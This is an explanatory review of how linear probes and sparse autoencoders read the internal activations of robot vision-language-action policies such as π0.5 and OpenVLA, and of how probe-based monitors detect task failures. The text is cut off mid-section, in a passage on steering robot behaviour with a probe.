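# Sparse autoencoders and linear probes in robot and multimodal action models

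## What do probes and sparse autoencoders measure inside a robot policy?

A robot policy is a function that maps a robot's sensor readings to its next movements. In a vision-language-action model (VLA), that function is a large neural network that takes camera images, a written instruction and often the robot's joint positions, and outputs motor commands. Engineers usually start from a vision-language model, already trained on images and text from the web, and train it further on robot demonstrations until it assigns high probability to the demonstrated actions. Nobody writes an explicit rule for grasping a cup, so when the robot misses the cup, engineers can only inspect the long lists of numbers that the network computes between the image and the movement.

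Linear probes and sparse autoencoders are two tools for reading the numbers a robot policy computes internally, and both come from research on other kinds of neural network. To use a probe, a researcher picks a quantity in advance, such as the height of the gripper, and tests whether a weighted sum of the numbers predicts it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits each list of numbers into a few components from a learned dictionary, without the researcher having to pick a quantity first. The researcher then tries to work out what each component represents.

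### From camera image to motor command

π0.5, a much-studied VLA from Physical Intelligence (Black, Brown and colleagues, *π0.5*, 2025), has two parts. The backbone is PaliGemma, a vision-language model with 18 layers. The action expert, a smaller network with 18 layers and 300 million parameters, generates the movements.

A forward pass starts with the camera images. A vision encoder cuts each image into patches and turns each patch into a vector. The words of the instruction also become vectors, as do the joint angles and the gripper's pose, which π0.5 takes in as text. Each vector occupies one place in a sequence, called a token position. At every layer of the backbone, an operation called attention mixes information between positions, so the vector at the word "plate" can carry information from the patches that show the plate. In the full system, the backbone then writes a short subtask,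 such as "pick up the plate", and the movements depend on this subtask and only indirectly on the broader command.

The action expert begins with noise. It receives 50 random vectors, one for each of the next 50 time steps, and these 50 action tokens attend to the backbone's positions and to one another at every layer. The method that turns noise into movement is called flow matching. During training, the engineers blend a demonstrated action a with noise ω in some proportion τ between 0 and 1:

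x = τa + (1 − τ)ω

The expert learns to predict the difference ω − a from the blend. At run time it starts from pure noise, then ten times predicts the difference and subtracts a tenth of it. The result is an action chunk of 50 time steps, or one second of movement on Physical Intelligence's mobile robots, which take 50 commands a second. The documentation of SGLang, a program for running such models, lists a public version of π0.5 for a simulated arm, with two camera images and seven numbers per time step, so one chunk is 350 numbers.

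In this design, the action expert reads from the backbone, but no position in the backbone attends to the expert, so a change made inside the expert cannot reach the backbone during the same pass. It can affect the backbone only later, through the next camera image, after the arm has moved.

### Discrete and continuous actions

OpenVLA, an open-source model with 7 billion parameters, has no separate expert. According to *OpenVLA* (2024), a vision encoder and a small projector feed image patches into the language model Llama 2, which then outputs the action as tokens, just as it outputs text. For each dimension of the action, the developers divided the range between the 1st and 99th percentile of the training data into 256 equal bins and replaced the 256 least-used entries in the vocabulary with these bins. If the range runs from −1 to 1, each bin is about 0.008 wide, and a command of 0.30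 lands in bin 166, counting from zero. The model outputs seven such tokens one after another, three for position, three for orientation and one for the gripper. According to *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025), it uses only a single current image and the instruction, with no history.

This is slow. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) reports 0.33 seconds for a single action on a data-centre graphics processor. The paper's variant, OpenVLA-OFT, keeps the backbone but changes how the model outputs actions. It inserts empty placeholders for eight future time steps, fills them all in one pass, and uses a small added network to map the final vectors directly to continuous values. Training minimises the absolute difference between the predicted and demonstrated actions (L1 regression). Average success on a standard simulated benchmark rose from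 76.5% to 97.1%.

| | π0.5 | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers that produce the action | 18, in the action expert | 32, in Llama 2 | 32, in Llama 2 |
| Numbers per activation there | 1,024 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Action tokens | 50, one per time step | 7, one per action dimension | 56, for 8 steps of 7 dimensions |
| Output | continuous, by flow matching | one of 256 bins per token | continuous, by L1 regression |
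| Passes to produce them | 10 through the expert | 7 | 1 |

"Action token" means different things in different models. In π0.5, one token holds the whole movement for a time step, while in OpenVLA-OFT it holds one dimension of that movement. The division between discrete and continuous models is also less strict than in the table, since π0.5 trained with discrete action tokens for 280,000 steps before Physical Intelligence added the action expert.

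### Reading a chosen quantity with a linear probe

The vector that a layer holds at one token position is an activation. A transformer layer does not overwrite this vector. It computes an update and adds it:

activation after the layer = activation before it + attention output + feed-forward output

Most probes and SAEs for robot policies read from the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to at every position. The action expert of π0.5 has 18 layers, 50 positions and 10 denoising steps, so it produces 9,000 activations for a single action chunk. A result from one combination of layer, position and denoising step may not hold at another.

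A linear probe is a weighted sum of the entries of an activation, fitted while the policy itself stays frozen. For a continuous quantity y, such as gripper height, the usual choice is ridge regression, which picks the weights w and offset c that minimise

Σ (y − w·h − c)² + λ‖w‖²

over recorded activations h. The last term penalises large weights, which matters when an activation has thousands of entries and some of them would fit the recordings by accident. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, a comparison of six robot policies, fit one such probe for each dimension of the action.

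In a small example, each activation vector has two entries. In four recorded frames the vectors are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the gripper is at 15, 13, 7 and 5 cm. Ridge regression with λ = 1 gives weights of 3.2 and 0.8 and an offset of 10. For the first frame, the probe predicts 3.2 + 0.8 + 10 = 14 cm, which is 1 cm too low because the penalty has shrunk the weights from the exact solution of 4 and 1.

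The standard score is R², the share of the variation in y that the probe accounts for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances of y from its mean)

R² is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that always guesses the mean. On the four frames above, the two sums are 2.72 and 68, so R² is 0.96, but the probe's weights were fitted to those same frames. Suppose three new frames have activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and true heights of 14, 11 and 5 cm. The probe predicts 13.2, 10.8 and 6.8 cm, and R² falls to 0.91. Only R² on held-out data, such as these three frames, is informative about the policy.

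When a probe predicts a category, such as whether the gripper is open or closed, it is a linear classifier. It computes a weighted sum of the activation's values for each category and picks the category with the largest sum. Its score is accuracy, the share of held-out cases it gets right. Accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline, because if the gripper is closed in 80% of the frames, a classifier that ignores the activation and always answers "closed" is right 80% of the time.

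A high probe score shows that a weighted sum of the activations can extract the information. It does not show whether later layers use that information, or even which quantity the probe measures. For example, if the arm descends at the same pace in every recording, a probe for height may be measuring elapsed time. Grant and colleagues therefore also remove the probe's direction from the activation and check how this affects the policy.

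### Splitting an activation into sparse features

Inspecting and naming single neurons, the individual entries of an activation, mostly fails as an alternative to choosing a quantity in advance. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) gives the two usual reasons: one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, and one concept is often spread over several neurons. Sparse autoencoders became a popular answer in language-model research in 2023 and 2024, first on a one-layer transformer and then on production models. Researchers hoped that a larger dictionary, with only a few entries active at a time, would give each concept its own entry.

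Most SAEs in robot work are of the TopK kind. They follow two equations:

z = TopK(E(h − b))

ĥ = Dz + b

The encoder E scores the activation h, minus a learned offset b, against every feature in the dictionary. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder D then multiplies each remaining feature's direction by its score and adds the results to get the reconstruction ĥ. Training minimises the squared distance between h and ĥ. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025), a study of language models, describes the procedure as selecting K vectors out of n and rebuilding the input from their weighted sum.

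Suppose an activation has two entries, (2, 4), the offset is zero, and the dictionary holds four directions: (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). If the encoder and decoder use the same directions, the scores are 2, 4, 4.4 and 0.8. With k = 1, the autoencoder keeps only the third feature, and the reconstruction is 4.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.64, 3.52). The squared error is 0.64, compared with a squared length of 20 for the original vector, so one feature captures nearly all of the activation even though both neurons are active.

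A whole SAE is scored with the same R² as before, computed on activations instead of gripper heights. Researchers sum the squared reconstruction errors over many activations and divide by the total squared distance of those activations from their mean. This gives the normalized error, and R² is one minus the normalized error. If the mean activation were zero, the example above would have a normalized error of 0.032 and an R² of 0.968.

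The idea of keeping only the largest entries goes back to Makhzani and Frey's *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013). Many later SAEs for language models instead penalized the sum of the feature strengths. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao and colleagues argued for returning to TopK because the penalty pushes every strength towards zero, whereas k directly sets the number of active features. They also found that TopK reconstructs better at equal sparsity.

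Dictionary size is less settled. Grant and colleagues use four or eight times as many features as the activation has entries, so an SAE on π0.5's action expert has 4,096 or 8,192 features, of which 64 are active at a time. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, use only as many features as entries, 1,024 in the expert, with the same 64 active. Larger dictionaries in their tests mostly added dead features, which never become active, and were no easier to interpret. About 6% of the dictionary is active at a time in the Swann and McGranahan study and 1.6% or less in the Grant study, so their feature counts are hard to compare even though both examine π0.5.

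### What changes when the output is a motion

In a language model, a researcher names a feature by collecting the passages of text on which it is most active and finding what they share. A robot policy has no such passages, so Swann and colleagues use trajectories, the recorded sequences of observations and actions. They count a feature as interpretable when the times at which it is active line up with a recognisable event or visual state, such as the gripper closing on an object. The evidence is a plot of the feature's activity over time beside a video, which is harder to judge than a list of sentences. It is also easy to confuse things that happen together, since during a grasp the gripper closes, the arm is stationary and an object fills the wrist camera's view.

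The sequence also contains different kinds of tokens. In OpenVLA-OFT, the same layers process 256 image positions per camera view, 56 action tokens and the words of the instruction. An SAE trained on every position would mostly learn about image patches. Grant and colleagues concentrate on the action side, where they typically trained an SAE on 500,000 activations, from 50 action tokens in each of about 10,000 forward passes. Swann and colleagues train on both the backbone and the expert. Researchers must also choose whether to encode the tokens one by one or average them first, which saves storage but makes it harder to tell which token a signal came from.

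The biggest difference from a language model is that a robot policy runs in a closed loop with the physical world. Each action moves the arm, which changes the next image and every later activation. A language model's output also feeds back into its input, but a robot's errors can persist in the physical scene, as when it knocks over a cup. Reconstruction scores are computed on recorded activations, so they don't measure these effects. Grant and colleagues trained SAEs on the original OpenVLA with an R² between 0.87 and 0.96. When they ran the policy with each reconstruction in place of the real activation, success was 0% at every layer except the last. They attribute this to the model's discrete action bins, because a small error shifts the choice into a neighbouring bin and the mistakes compound over the seven tokens of an action. With OpenVLA-OFT, the same kind of replacement left success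 at 99.2%.

The contrast does not establish that the bins are the cause. OpenVLA-OFT removes token-by-token generation as well as discretisation, so it also loses the feedback from one token to the next. And the policy kept working with a reconstruction at the last layer, even though that reconstruction feeds directly into the choice of bin. Errors that grow through the remaining layers probably matter too.

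Claims about what a feature does therefore have to be tested in rollouts, which are complete attempts at a task with the policy in control. In simulation, the environment checks at the end of each rollout whether the task is done, and the success rate is the share of rollouts that pass. The usual benchmark is LIBERO, which simulates tabletop tasks for a single robot arm in four suites of ten tasks each. Three suites vary the goal (Goal), the object (Object) or the layout (Spatial), and the fourth (LIBERO-10, also called LIBERO-Long) combines these variations in longer and more varied tasks. For real-world data, several studies use DROID, a collection of real-robot demonstrations so varied that OpenVLA could not fit it well and dropped it for the final third of training.

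Success rates are noisy. If a policy's true success rate is 90%, a test with 50 rollouts will usually give a rate within about 8 percentage points of that, and a test with 500 within about 3. Grant and colleagues ran more than 420,000 rollouts in total, with 20 to 50 per task for their main results but only 3 or 5 for some early sweeps. Even in some of their tests with 500 rollouts, all 50 attempts at a task began from the same arrangement of objects, so the result may not carry over to other arrangements.

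A success rate also doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. An arm that freezes and an arm that reaches for the wrong object both score zero, though the faults are different. On real robots, Physical Intelligence gives partial credit, for example one point for each dish picked up and another for each dish in the sink. Grant and colleagues compare the actions themselves, using the cosine similarity between the movements in two rollouts, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. This measure can distinguish a policy that has switched to another task from one that has broken down.

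## What can a linear probe read from a robot policy?

Fitting a probe takes many activations labelled with the correct answer, and a simulator can provide these labels automatically because it stores the position of every object. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) used such labels in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* to test whether OpenVLA's activations contain facts that a person could put into words, such as "the bowl is on the plate". They studied a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO-Spatial, a suite of ten tasks in which the arm has to pick up a black bowl and put it on a plate. The instruction for each task describes where the bowl is.

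### Object relations and grasps in OpenVLA

Lu and colleagues wrote detector functions that check 236 facts in every frame. Of these, 224 are about objects, such as whether one object is behind, left of, on or inside another, or whether a drawer is open. The other 12 are about the action, namely whether the gripper holds a given object and which object the arm should move towards next.

Each fact is either true or false, so the probe computes a separate weighted sum for each one and converts it into a probability:

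p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = w·h + c

A sum of 2, for example, gives a probability of 0.88. Lu and colleagues trained one probe for the object facts and one for the action facts at each of 33 depths: the input to Llama 2 (layer 0) and the outputs of its 32 layers. The data came from five successful rollouts of each task, 50 in total. They put each whole rollout in either the training set or the test set, because neighbouring frames are almost identical and splitting frames at random would put near-copies of the training frames in the test set. They also dropped facts that were true in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of the training frames.

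Probe accuracy was above 90% at most layers for both object and action facts. Only layer 0 had clearly lower accuracy, and this was true for every type of fact. Lu and colleagues did not find the pattern they had expected, with object facts easiest to read in early layers and action facts in late ones.

Lu and colleagues did not balance the data or report the score of a constant answer, which could be close to 99% for the rarest facts that passed their filter. The score at layer 0 partly substitutes for this baseline, because a probe can learn a constant answer from any layer by adjusting its offset c. The constant answer therefore probably scores no better than layer 0, and the later layers must add some information, though the published averages don't show how much.

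The paper says the test may have been too easy. Apart from the two black bowls, every object starts in the same place in all ten tasks, and the arm must always move one of those bowls to the plate.

### Predicting how the scene will change

Those probes describe the current frame. Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, asked whether the activations also contain information about what happens next. They summarised each camera image by averaging the vectors of its patches as they enter the language model. The result is one embedding per time step, e(t), and the probe's target is the change in this embedding over the next K steps:

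Δe = e(t + K) − e(t)

They chose to predict the change in the embedding because the future embedding is too easy to predict. Suppose an embedding has a single entry, with values of 0, 10, 20 and 30 in four frames and 1, 9, 21 and 29 one step later. Predicting that each value will stay the same gives an error of 1 each time, but still an R² of 0.99. The changes are +1, −1, +1 and −1, and predicting zero for all of them gives an R² of 0.

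Molinari and colleagues used 400 LIBERO episodes, 100 from each suite. They took activations from layers 7, 15, 22 and 30, averaged over token positions, and trained linear probes with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights (lasso) and small neural network probes. The table gives R² on test data for the best probe in each case.

| Suite | 1 step ahead | 3 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
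| Goal | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Object | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Spatial | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| LIBERO-10 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.52 |

Changes over 30 steps are easier to predict than changes over a single step, because single-step changes are mostly noise, while the arm's movement dominates over 30 steps. R² fell beyond about 100 steps. The middle layers generally gave the best results. The linear probe scored higher than the neural network in 42 of 48 comparisons, but the difference was within the 95% margin of error in 35 of the 48. The neural network may also have needed more than 400 episodes.

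To check that the policy's own computation contributes something, Molinari and colleagues trained the same kinds of probe on the embedding e(t) alone. Probes with access to activations did better in every suite and at every distance. But in 12 of the 16 cases in the table, the best probe received both the embedding and the activation, so its score doesn't measure the activation alone.

Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA has an internal world model, meaning that it represents how the environment changes from one state to the next. Their results could also be explained by information about the movement OpenVLA is about to output. That movement changes the picture in a fairly regular way, so information about it would be enough to predict much of Δe. The probes were fitted to episodes that followed one course of action, so they predict what happens if the robot carries on as usual.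 A world model would also predict what would happen if the arm did something else, which a planner would need.

The embedding baseline also has a weakness, because averaging the patches blurs where things are before the probe is applied. The policy's layers can combine patches before they are averaged, for instance to compute the distance from gripper to bowl. This mixing might give activations an advantage in any network of this design. But in an early training checkpoint of OpenVLA, the embeddings sometimes did better than the activations, so training seems to have produced at least part of the advantage.

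Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, define a probe for the missing "what if" case. It predicts a physical quantity after a candidate action u, with weights γ that depend on that action:

future value = h · γ(u)

Suppose an activation is (10, 1), where the first entry is the height of a cup in centimetres. An ordinary probe with weights (1, 0) reads the current height. A probe whose weights depend on the action can predict the height after that action. The weights are (1, 6) for an action that lifts the cup by 6 cm, which gives a prediction of 16 cm, and (1, −3) for one that lowers it by 3 cm, which gives 7 cm. Jeong and colleagues compute the weights from the action's path signature, a list of integrals that records how far the action goes in each direction and in what order.

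They prove that, for a broad class of physical systems and under technical conditions, some representation allows such predictions to any desired accuracy. The proof does not show that training a policy produces that representation. They also report that linear probes remained competitive with far more flexible nonlinear probes on OpenVLA-OFT.

### Task, state and goal in different policies

Grant and colleagues fitted probes to several architectures, including two not yet introduced in this report, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5. SmolVLA has 450 million parameters and, like π0.5, consists of a backbone and an action expert. GR00T N1.5, a 3-billion-parameter model designed for humanoid robots, passes the output of a frozen vision-language model to a separate transformer that generates the actions.

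| Policy | Where the probe reads | What it predicts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Llama 2 | which task is running | 97.7–100% |
| GR00T N1.5 | all layers | which task is running | 100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Llama 2 | length of the episode | R² 0.87 |
| π0.5 | action expert | action dimensions | R² 0.97–0.98 |
| π0.5 | action expert | state | R² 0.45 |
| SmolVLA | action expert | state | 0.58 of the oracle's R² |
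| SmolVLA | backbone | state | 0.13 of the oracle's R² |
| π0.5 | backbone, layer 13 | goal | 76.4% |
| π0.5 | action expert, layer 9 | goal | 66.4% |

Grant and colleagues also trained probes for whether a rollout will succeed and for the kind of instruction the policy received.

The action scores for π0.5 are the least surprising, because the expert exists to generate actions and its last layers are only a short step from the output. State is much harder to read from the same network. The two SmolVLA scores use a different measure, the oracle ratio:

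oracle ratio = R² of the probe / R² of the oracle

Grant and colleagues describe the ratio as the fraction of the true state that a linear probe can recover from the activations. They don't say what the oracle is. It is most likely a predictor that receives the simulator's exact state, and the label "h=10" beside both scores suggests a target ten steps ahead. Even the exact current state would not fully determine such a target, so it makes sense to divide the probe's score by the best achievable one. If the oracle had an R² of 0.80, for example, the probe's R² would be about 0.46 on SmolVLA's expert and 0.10 on its backbone. These values can't be recovered from the ratio alone, since 0.46/0.80 and 0.12/0.20 are nearly equal. The ratio also can't be compared directly with the 0.45 for π0.5, which is a plain R².

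The comparison within SmolVLA is more informative. The expert's ratio is about 4.5 times the backbone's, even though its activations have only 480 entries and the backbone's have 960. However, Grant and colleagues intervene in SmolVLA on the output of each layer's feed-forward part instead of the full residual stream. If their probes read from the same place, the gap may be exaggerated, because the backbone could contain more information about the state than 0.13 suggests.

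Grant and colleagues see this as half of a division of labour, in which the expert encodes the state and the backbone encodes the goal. Their evidence that the backbone encodes the goal comes from π0.5. In its backbone, goal classification accuracy rises from 56.4% at layer 0 to 76.4% at layer 13, then falls to 68.9% at layer 17. In the expert, it stays nearly flat, at 64.0%, 66.4% and 62.6% for layers 0, 9 and 17.

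Grant and colleagues report a gap of 14 percentage points between the backbone's best layer and the expert's last. The gap is 10 points between the two best layers and 6 between the two last layers, and at layer 0 the expert scores 8 points higher. The choice of classifier matters about as much as the choice of layers. For the expert's layer 17, the paper also reports 71.9% from linear discriminant analysis, which looks for the directions that best separate known groups. That test covered four tasks and 114 samples, so its margin of error is about 8 points either way. These scores are weak evidence that the backbone carries the goal in a more accessible form than the expert, though it may well do so.

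### When scene, task and time vary together

Each of the ten tasks in a LIBERO suite has a different instruction, which the policy receives as input, so the text alone is enough to identify the task. The near-perfect scores of task probes on OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T therefore show only that this information is still present in the probed layers. Similarly, π0.5 receives its joint angles and gripper pose as text, so a state probe could be recovering that input.

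A linear probe on OpenVLA-OFT predicts episode length for the Goal suite with an R² of 0.845 at the first layer, even though no single frame directly shows how long a rollout will last. The probe most likely identifies the task and outputs its typical length. If two equally common tasks take 100 and 200 steps on average, each with a standard deviation of 10, predicting the task's average alone gives an R² of 0.96.

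The probes for object relations in Lu and colleagues' study could use the same shortcut. Splitting the data by rollout keeps near-identical frames from appearing in both the training and test sets, but all ten tasks can still appear in both. Since the layout of the objects depends on the task, a probe that recognises the layout could predict most of the relations that hold at the start. Later relations change in a predictable order, because the arm approaches, grasps, carries and releases. A probe might therefore predict most relations from the task and elapsed time alone.

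Three controls can narrow down why a probe succeeds. Researchers can train the probe on some tasks or scenes and test it on others, so memorised layouts don't help. They can shuffle the labels and refit, which shows how well a probe scores by overfitting alone. They can also fit the same probe to the raw input to see whether the policy has made the information easier to read.

| | Split between training and test data | Held-out tasks or scenes | Shuffled labels | Raw-input baseline |
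|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | by whole rollout | none reported | none reported | none reported |
| Molinari and colleagues | in time order, 70% / 15% / 15% | none reported | yes, 100 shuffles per probe | yes, image embeddings |
| Grant and colleagues | five-fold cross-validation for the 71.9% goal score | none reported | none reported | none reported |

Molinari and colleagues have the best controls of the three. They ran the shuffling test on all 123 of their probes that had a positive R², and none of the shuffled versions could predict anything, so overfitting is an unlikely explanation. The test does not rule out the shortcuts, because shuffling destroys every link between activations and labels, including links that run through the task or the time step. A probe that had learned only how far along the episode is would also pass.

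The most useful addition would be a test on held-out tasks. If a probe for "left of" were trained on nine layouts and still worked on a tenth, a lookup table could not explain its success. A simpler check would be to fit a model that receives only the task number and the time step, then measure how much accuracy the activations add.

Another option is to change the data so that the quantities no longer vary together. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) pairs each of ten LIBERO-Object scenes with six target objects. The scene and the robot's starting position stay fixed while the instruction changes, so a probe cannot predict the target from the scene alone.

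A monitor can safely rely on these correlations if it is only used on the same ten tasks. But they are a problem for anyone who wants to claim that the policy represents "left of" in a general way, or to use the probe in a new kitchen.

### Removing what a probe has found

To test whether the policy uses what a probe has found, researchers can project the probe's direction w out of the activation:

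h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

The gripper-height probe from the previous section had weights of (3.2, 0.8) and an offset of 10. Projection changes the activation (1, 1) to roughly (−0.18, 0.71), and the probe now predicts 10 cm. It predicts 10 cm for every other frame too, because w·h′ is always zero. Since 10 cm is also the mean height, R² is exactly 0. This follows from the algebra and would happen with any network, even one whose later layers don't use gripper height. Grant and colleagues report that R² for π0.5's actions falls from 0.97–0.98 to about 0 after projection, and they note that this happens "by construction".

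Information can remain in an activation even when the R² is 0. Suppose the first entry of an activation is the height plus a disturbance, and the second is the disturbance alone. A probe can recover the height exactly by subtracting the second entry from the first. Projecting out this probe's direction leaves an activation proportional to the height plus twice the disturbance. If the height and disturbance are independent and have equal variance, a new probe fitted to what remains has an R² of 0.2, and later layers could use the same remaining information.

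The informative test is to run the robot with the direction removed. Grant and colleagues report that rollouts then fail, and they conclude that π0.5 relies on these directions. But they give no success rate for this test and no comparison with removing other directions of the same size. The comparison matters because π0.5 is easy to disrupt. In a separate experiment, they replaced the activations in two late layers of the expert with random vectors of the same length, and success fell from 95% to 30% on the Goal suite and from 92% to 0% on the Object suite. Replacing whole activations is a far larger change than removing a few directions, but the result shows that failure alone is not evidence that a particular direction mattered.

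In another experiment in the same study, Grant and colleagues replaced the information instead of deleting it. They identified the 20 of the 1,024 entries in the expert's layer 17 that best separate the goals, and copied them from a rollout of one task into a rollout of another, for five pairs of tasks. The robot still completed its original task every time on three pairs and 67% of the time on a fourth. When they copied all 1,024 entries, success fell to 0% on four of the five pairs.

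In their view, this is evidence that goal identity and motor execution occupy separate parts of the activation. But copying 15 entries associated with movement along the x, y and z axes was just as harmless, and those entries should have mattered if the test could detect the use of a few entries at a time. The same information may also be present in other entries or reach the output through other layers, in which case the policy could still work without the entries that best reveal its goal.

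## Can probes monitor and correct a robot while it moves?

A probe can warn of a failure, such as a dropped cup, by detecting an activation pattern that reliably precedes it, even if later layers of the policy don't use that pattern. Correcting the robot is harder, because changing an activation only helps if it alters the robot's movement as intended.

### Raising an alarm

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, built a monitor for π0.5 from a single linear probe. The probe predicts how much of the task remains. In a successful demonstration that lasts T steps, the label at step t is

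ζ = 1 − t/T

which falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. These labels need no human annotator, and the training data contain no failures. The probe takes activations from the PaliGemma backbone, averages them over token positions and computes one weighted sum with about 2,000 weights. The paper does not say which layer it uses.

During a rollout, the monitor compares this prediction with a clock. If successful demonstrations last μ steps on average, the alarm score is

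s = predicted ζ − (1 − t/μ)

and the monitor raises an alarm when s exceeds a threshold. With an average of 200 steps, a quarter of the task should remain at step 150. If the arm has dropped the cup and the probe still predicts 0.6, the score is 0.35. A robot that is ahead of schedule gets a negative score and no alarm.

*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) trained a detector directly on failures. The detector, a small neural network rather than a linear probe, reads the policy's last layer and outputs a failure score at every step. The MLP version scores each step separately and adds up the scores, while the LSTM version carries a memory from step to step. Each training rollout has a single label, success or failure, so the early steps of a failed rollout count as failures even if nothing had gone wrong yet.

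Gu and colleagues set the threshold using conformal prediction. They record the scores of successful rollouts and choose a limit, which can vary over time, so that the score of a new successful rollout stays below it with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The guarantee assumes that new rollouts resemble the recorded ones.

Monitors are usually compared by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested both kinds of monitor on 600 rollouts of π0.5 in VLABench, a simulated manipulation benchmark, with equal numbers of successes and failures. The progress probe had an AUROC of 0.909 for whole rollouts, compared with 0.930 for SAFE's MLP and 0.923 for its LSTM. The gap between the progress probe and the MLP was larger for individual time steps, where the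 probe had an AUROC of 0.788 and the MLP had 0.894.

The table shows how many failures each monitor caught when it raised false alarms in 5% of successful rollouts. Robometer, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, estimates progress from video.

| Monitor | Failures in training data | Caught by halfway | By three quarters | By the end | Average detection point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
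| Progress probe | no | 19% | 54% | 64% | 60% of the episode |
| SAFE (MLP) | yes | 8% | 41% | 77% | 75% |
| SAFE (LSTM) | yes | 37% | 59% | 72% | 53% |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | yes | 34% | 62% | 72% | 56% |

The progress probe takes 0.026 milliseconds per prediction, compared with 550 milliseconds for Robometer, but it misses 36% of failures. False alarms also matter more in ordinary use, where failures are rarer than in a test set where half the rollouts fail. If a policy failed in 100 of 1,000 rollouts, the probe would correctly flag 64 of the failures and raise false alarms on 45 of the 900 successes.

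Part of the AUROC may come from elapsed time. Failed rollouts usually run until the time limit, while successful ones end early, so even a probe that always predicted 0.5 would give a score that rises with time and peaks higher in failed rollouts. Bhardwaj and colleagues do not report a monitor based on time alone. They applied the same alarm rule to probes on other models, and a probe on Robometer's activations, without fine-tuning, reached only 0.61, so elapsed time does not guarantee a high AUROC. A probe on the original PaliGemma, before any training on robot actions, reached 0.88, compared with 0.93 for π0.5 in that experiment.

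PaliGemma is also a useful baseline for the progress predictions. On successful rollouts, R² was 0.69 for PaliGemma and 0.83 for π0.5, so robot training improves a signal that is already largely present in PaliGemma. An earlier paper from the same group, *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), used a much weaker baseline, a linear probe on raw observations. The paper trained its probes on 50 episodes of adding a condiment and tested them on 100 episodes outside the training distribution. R² was 0.807 for π0.5's embeddings and below −2,600 for the raw observations. The second result mainly shows that a linear model fitted to raw observations can fail badly on new data.

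### New tasks and late alarms

Bhardwaj and colleagues trained the monitors on three of the six VLABench tasks and tested them on the other three, for all 20 possible splits. The progress probe's AUROC for whole rollouts was 0.900, almost the same as before, and SAFE's MLP scored 0.896. The test tasks were new only to the monitors, since π0.5 had been fine-tuned on all six.

The clock also requires an expected duration for each new task. The published formula uses the average length of all the training demonstrations. If that average is 200 steps and a new task normally takes 400, a perfect probe predicts 0.5 at step 200 while the clock reads 0, so a robot that is exactly on schedule gets a score of 0.5.

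Bhardwaj and colleagues ran six tasks on a real Franka arm, with 20 rollouts each, half of them failures. AUROC for individual time steps ranged from 0.92 for moving an open bag of candy to 0.26, worse than guessing, for pouring coffee beans. They suggest that a small spill may barely change the activations. But the score for bean pouring rose to 0.84 when they left that task out of the training data, and their explanation doesn't account for this. The paper may contain a misprint, since the six scores average 0.72 but the reported average is 0.78, which would require a bean score of 0.62. The individual scores are also imprecise because each task had only ten failures. The average AUROC over held-out tasks was 0.81.

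Gu and colleagues also held out tasks, and across four combinations of policy and simulator, the MLP's average AUROC was 0.81 on tasks in the training data and 0.78 on held-out tasks. The best alternative on held-out tasks, which measures how close an activation is to stored successes and failures, scored 0.74. But on π0-FAST, a related policy that outputs discrete action tokens, a method based on disagreement between successive action chunks scored 0.85 on held-out tasks, slightly above both versions of SAFE. They then tested 13 tasks on a real arm, with three held out at a time, and the MLP had the highest score. They had not fine-tuned the policy on those 13 tasks, so this is a harder test of transfer than the one in VLABench.

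A monitor's accuracy on LIBERO is hard to interpret because most rollouts succeed. In the baseline runs of Grant and colleagues, GR00T N1.5 succeeds in 95.6% of LIBERO-Object rollouts, so a monitor that always predicts success would be 95.6% accurate. A probe that recognises the task could also rank rollouts by each task's usual success rate without detecting anything about the current attempt. Using equal numbers of successes and failures for every task would remove both shortcuts.

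A correct alarm can still come too late to prevent a failure. In two of SAFE's real-robot examples, the alarm comes after the arm has frozen or the object has slipped from the gripper. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, therefore marked when each failure began and trained a recurrent probe only on the steps before it, so that the probe would learn to recognize a rollout that is about to fail rather than one that has already failed. On tasks absent from training, the probe improved on the strongest learned baseline by up to 30% in their measure of early detection.

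They also set the threshold to keep false alarms below a maximum rate and to catch at least a minimum share of failures before they begin. When the tasks stayed the same, both limits held in every run that passed calibration. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40–86% of such runs, compared with 0–21% for other detectors. A monitor can therefore still rank rollouts fairly well on a new task but exceed its false-alarm limit.

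### Moving a reading into a target range

An alarm can stop the robot or call a person. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, use a probe to change the behaviour instead. At a chosen backbone layer, they average the activations over token positions to get a vector x. A linear probe, which they call an observer, then predicts the feature:

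f(x) = w·x + c

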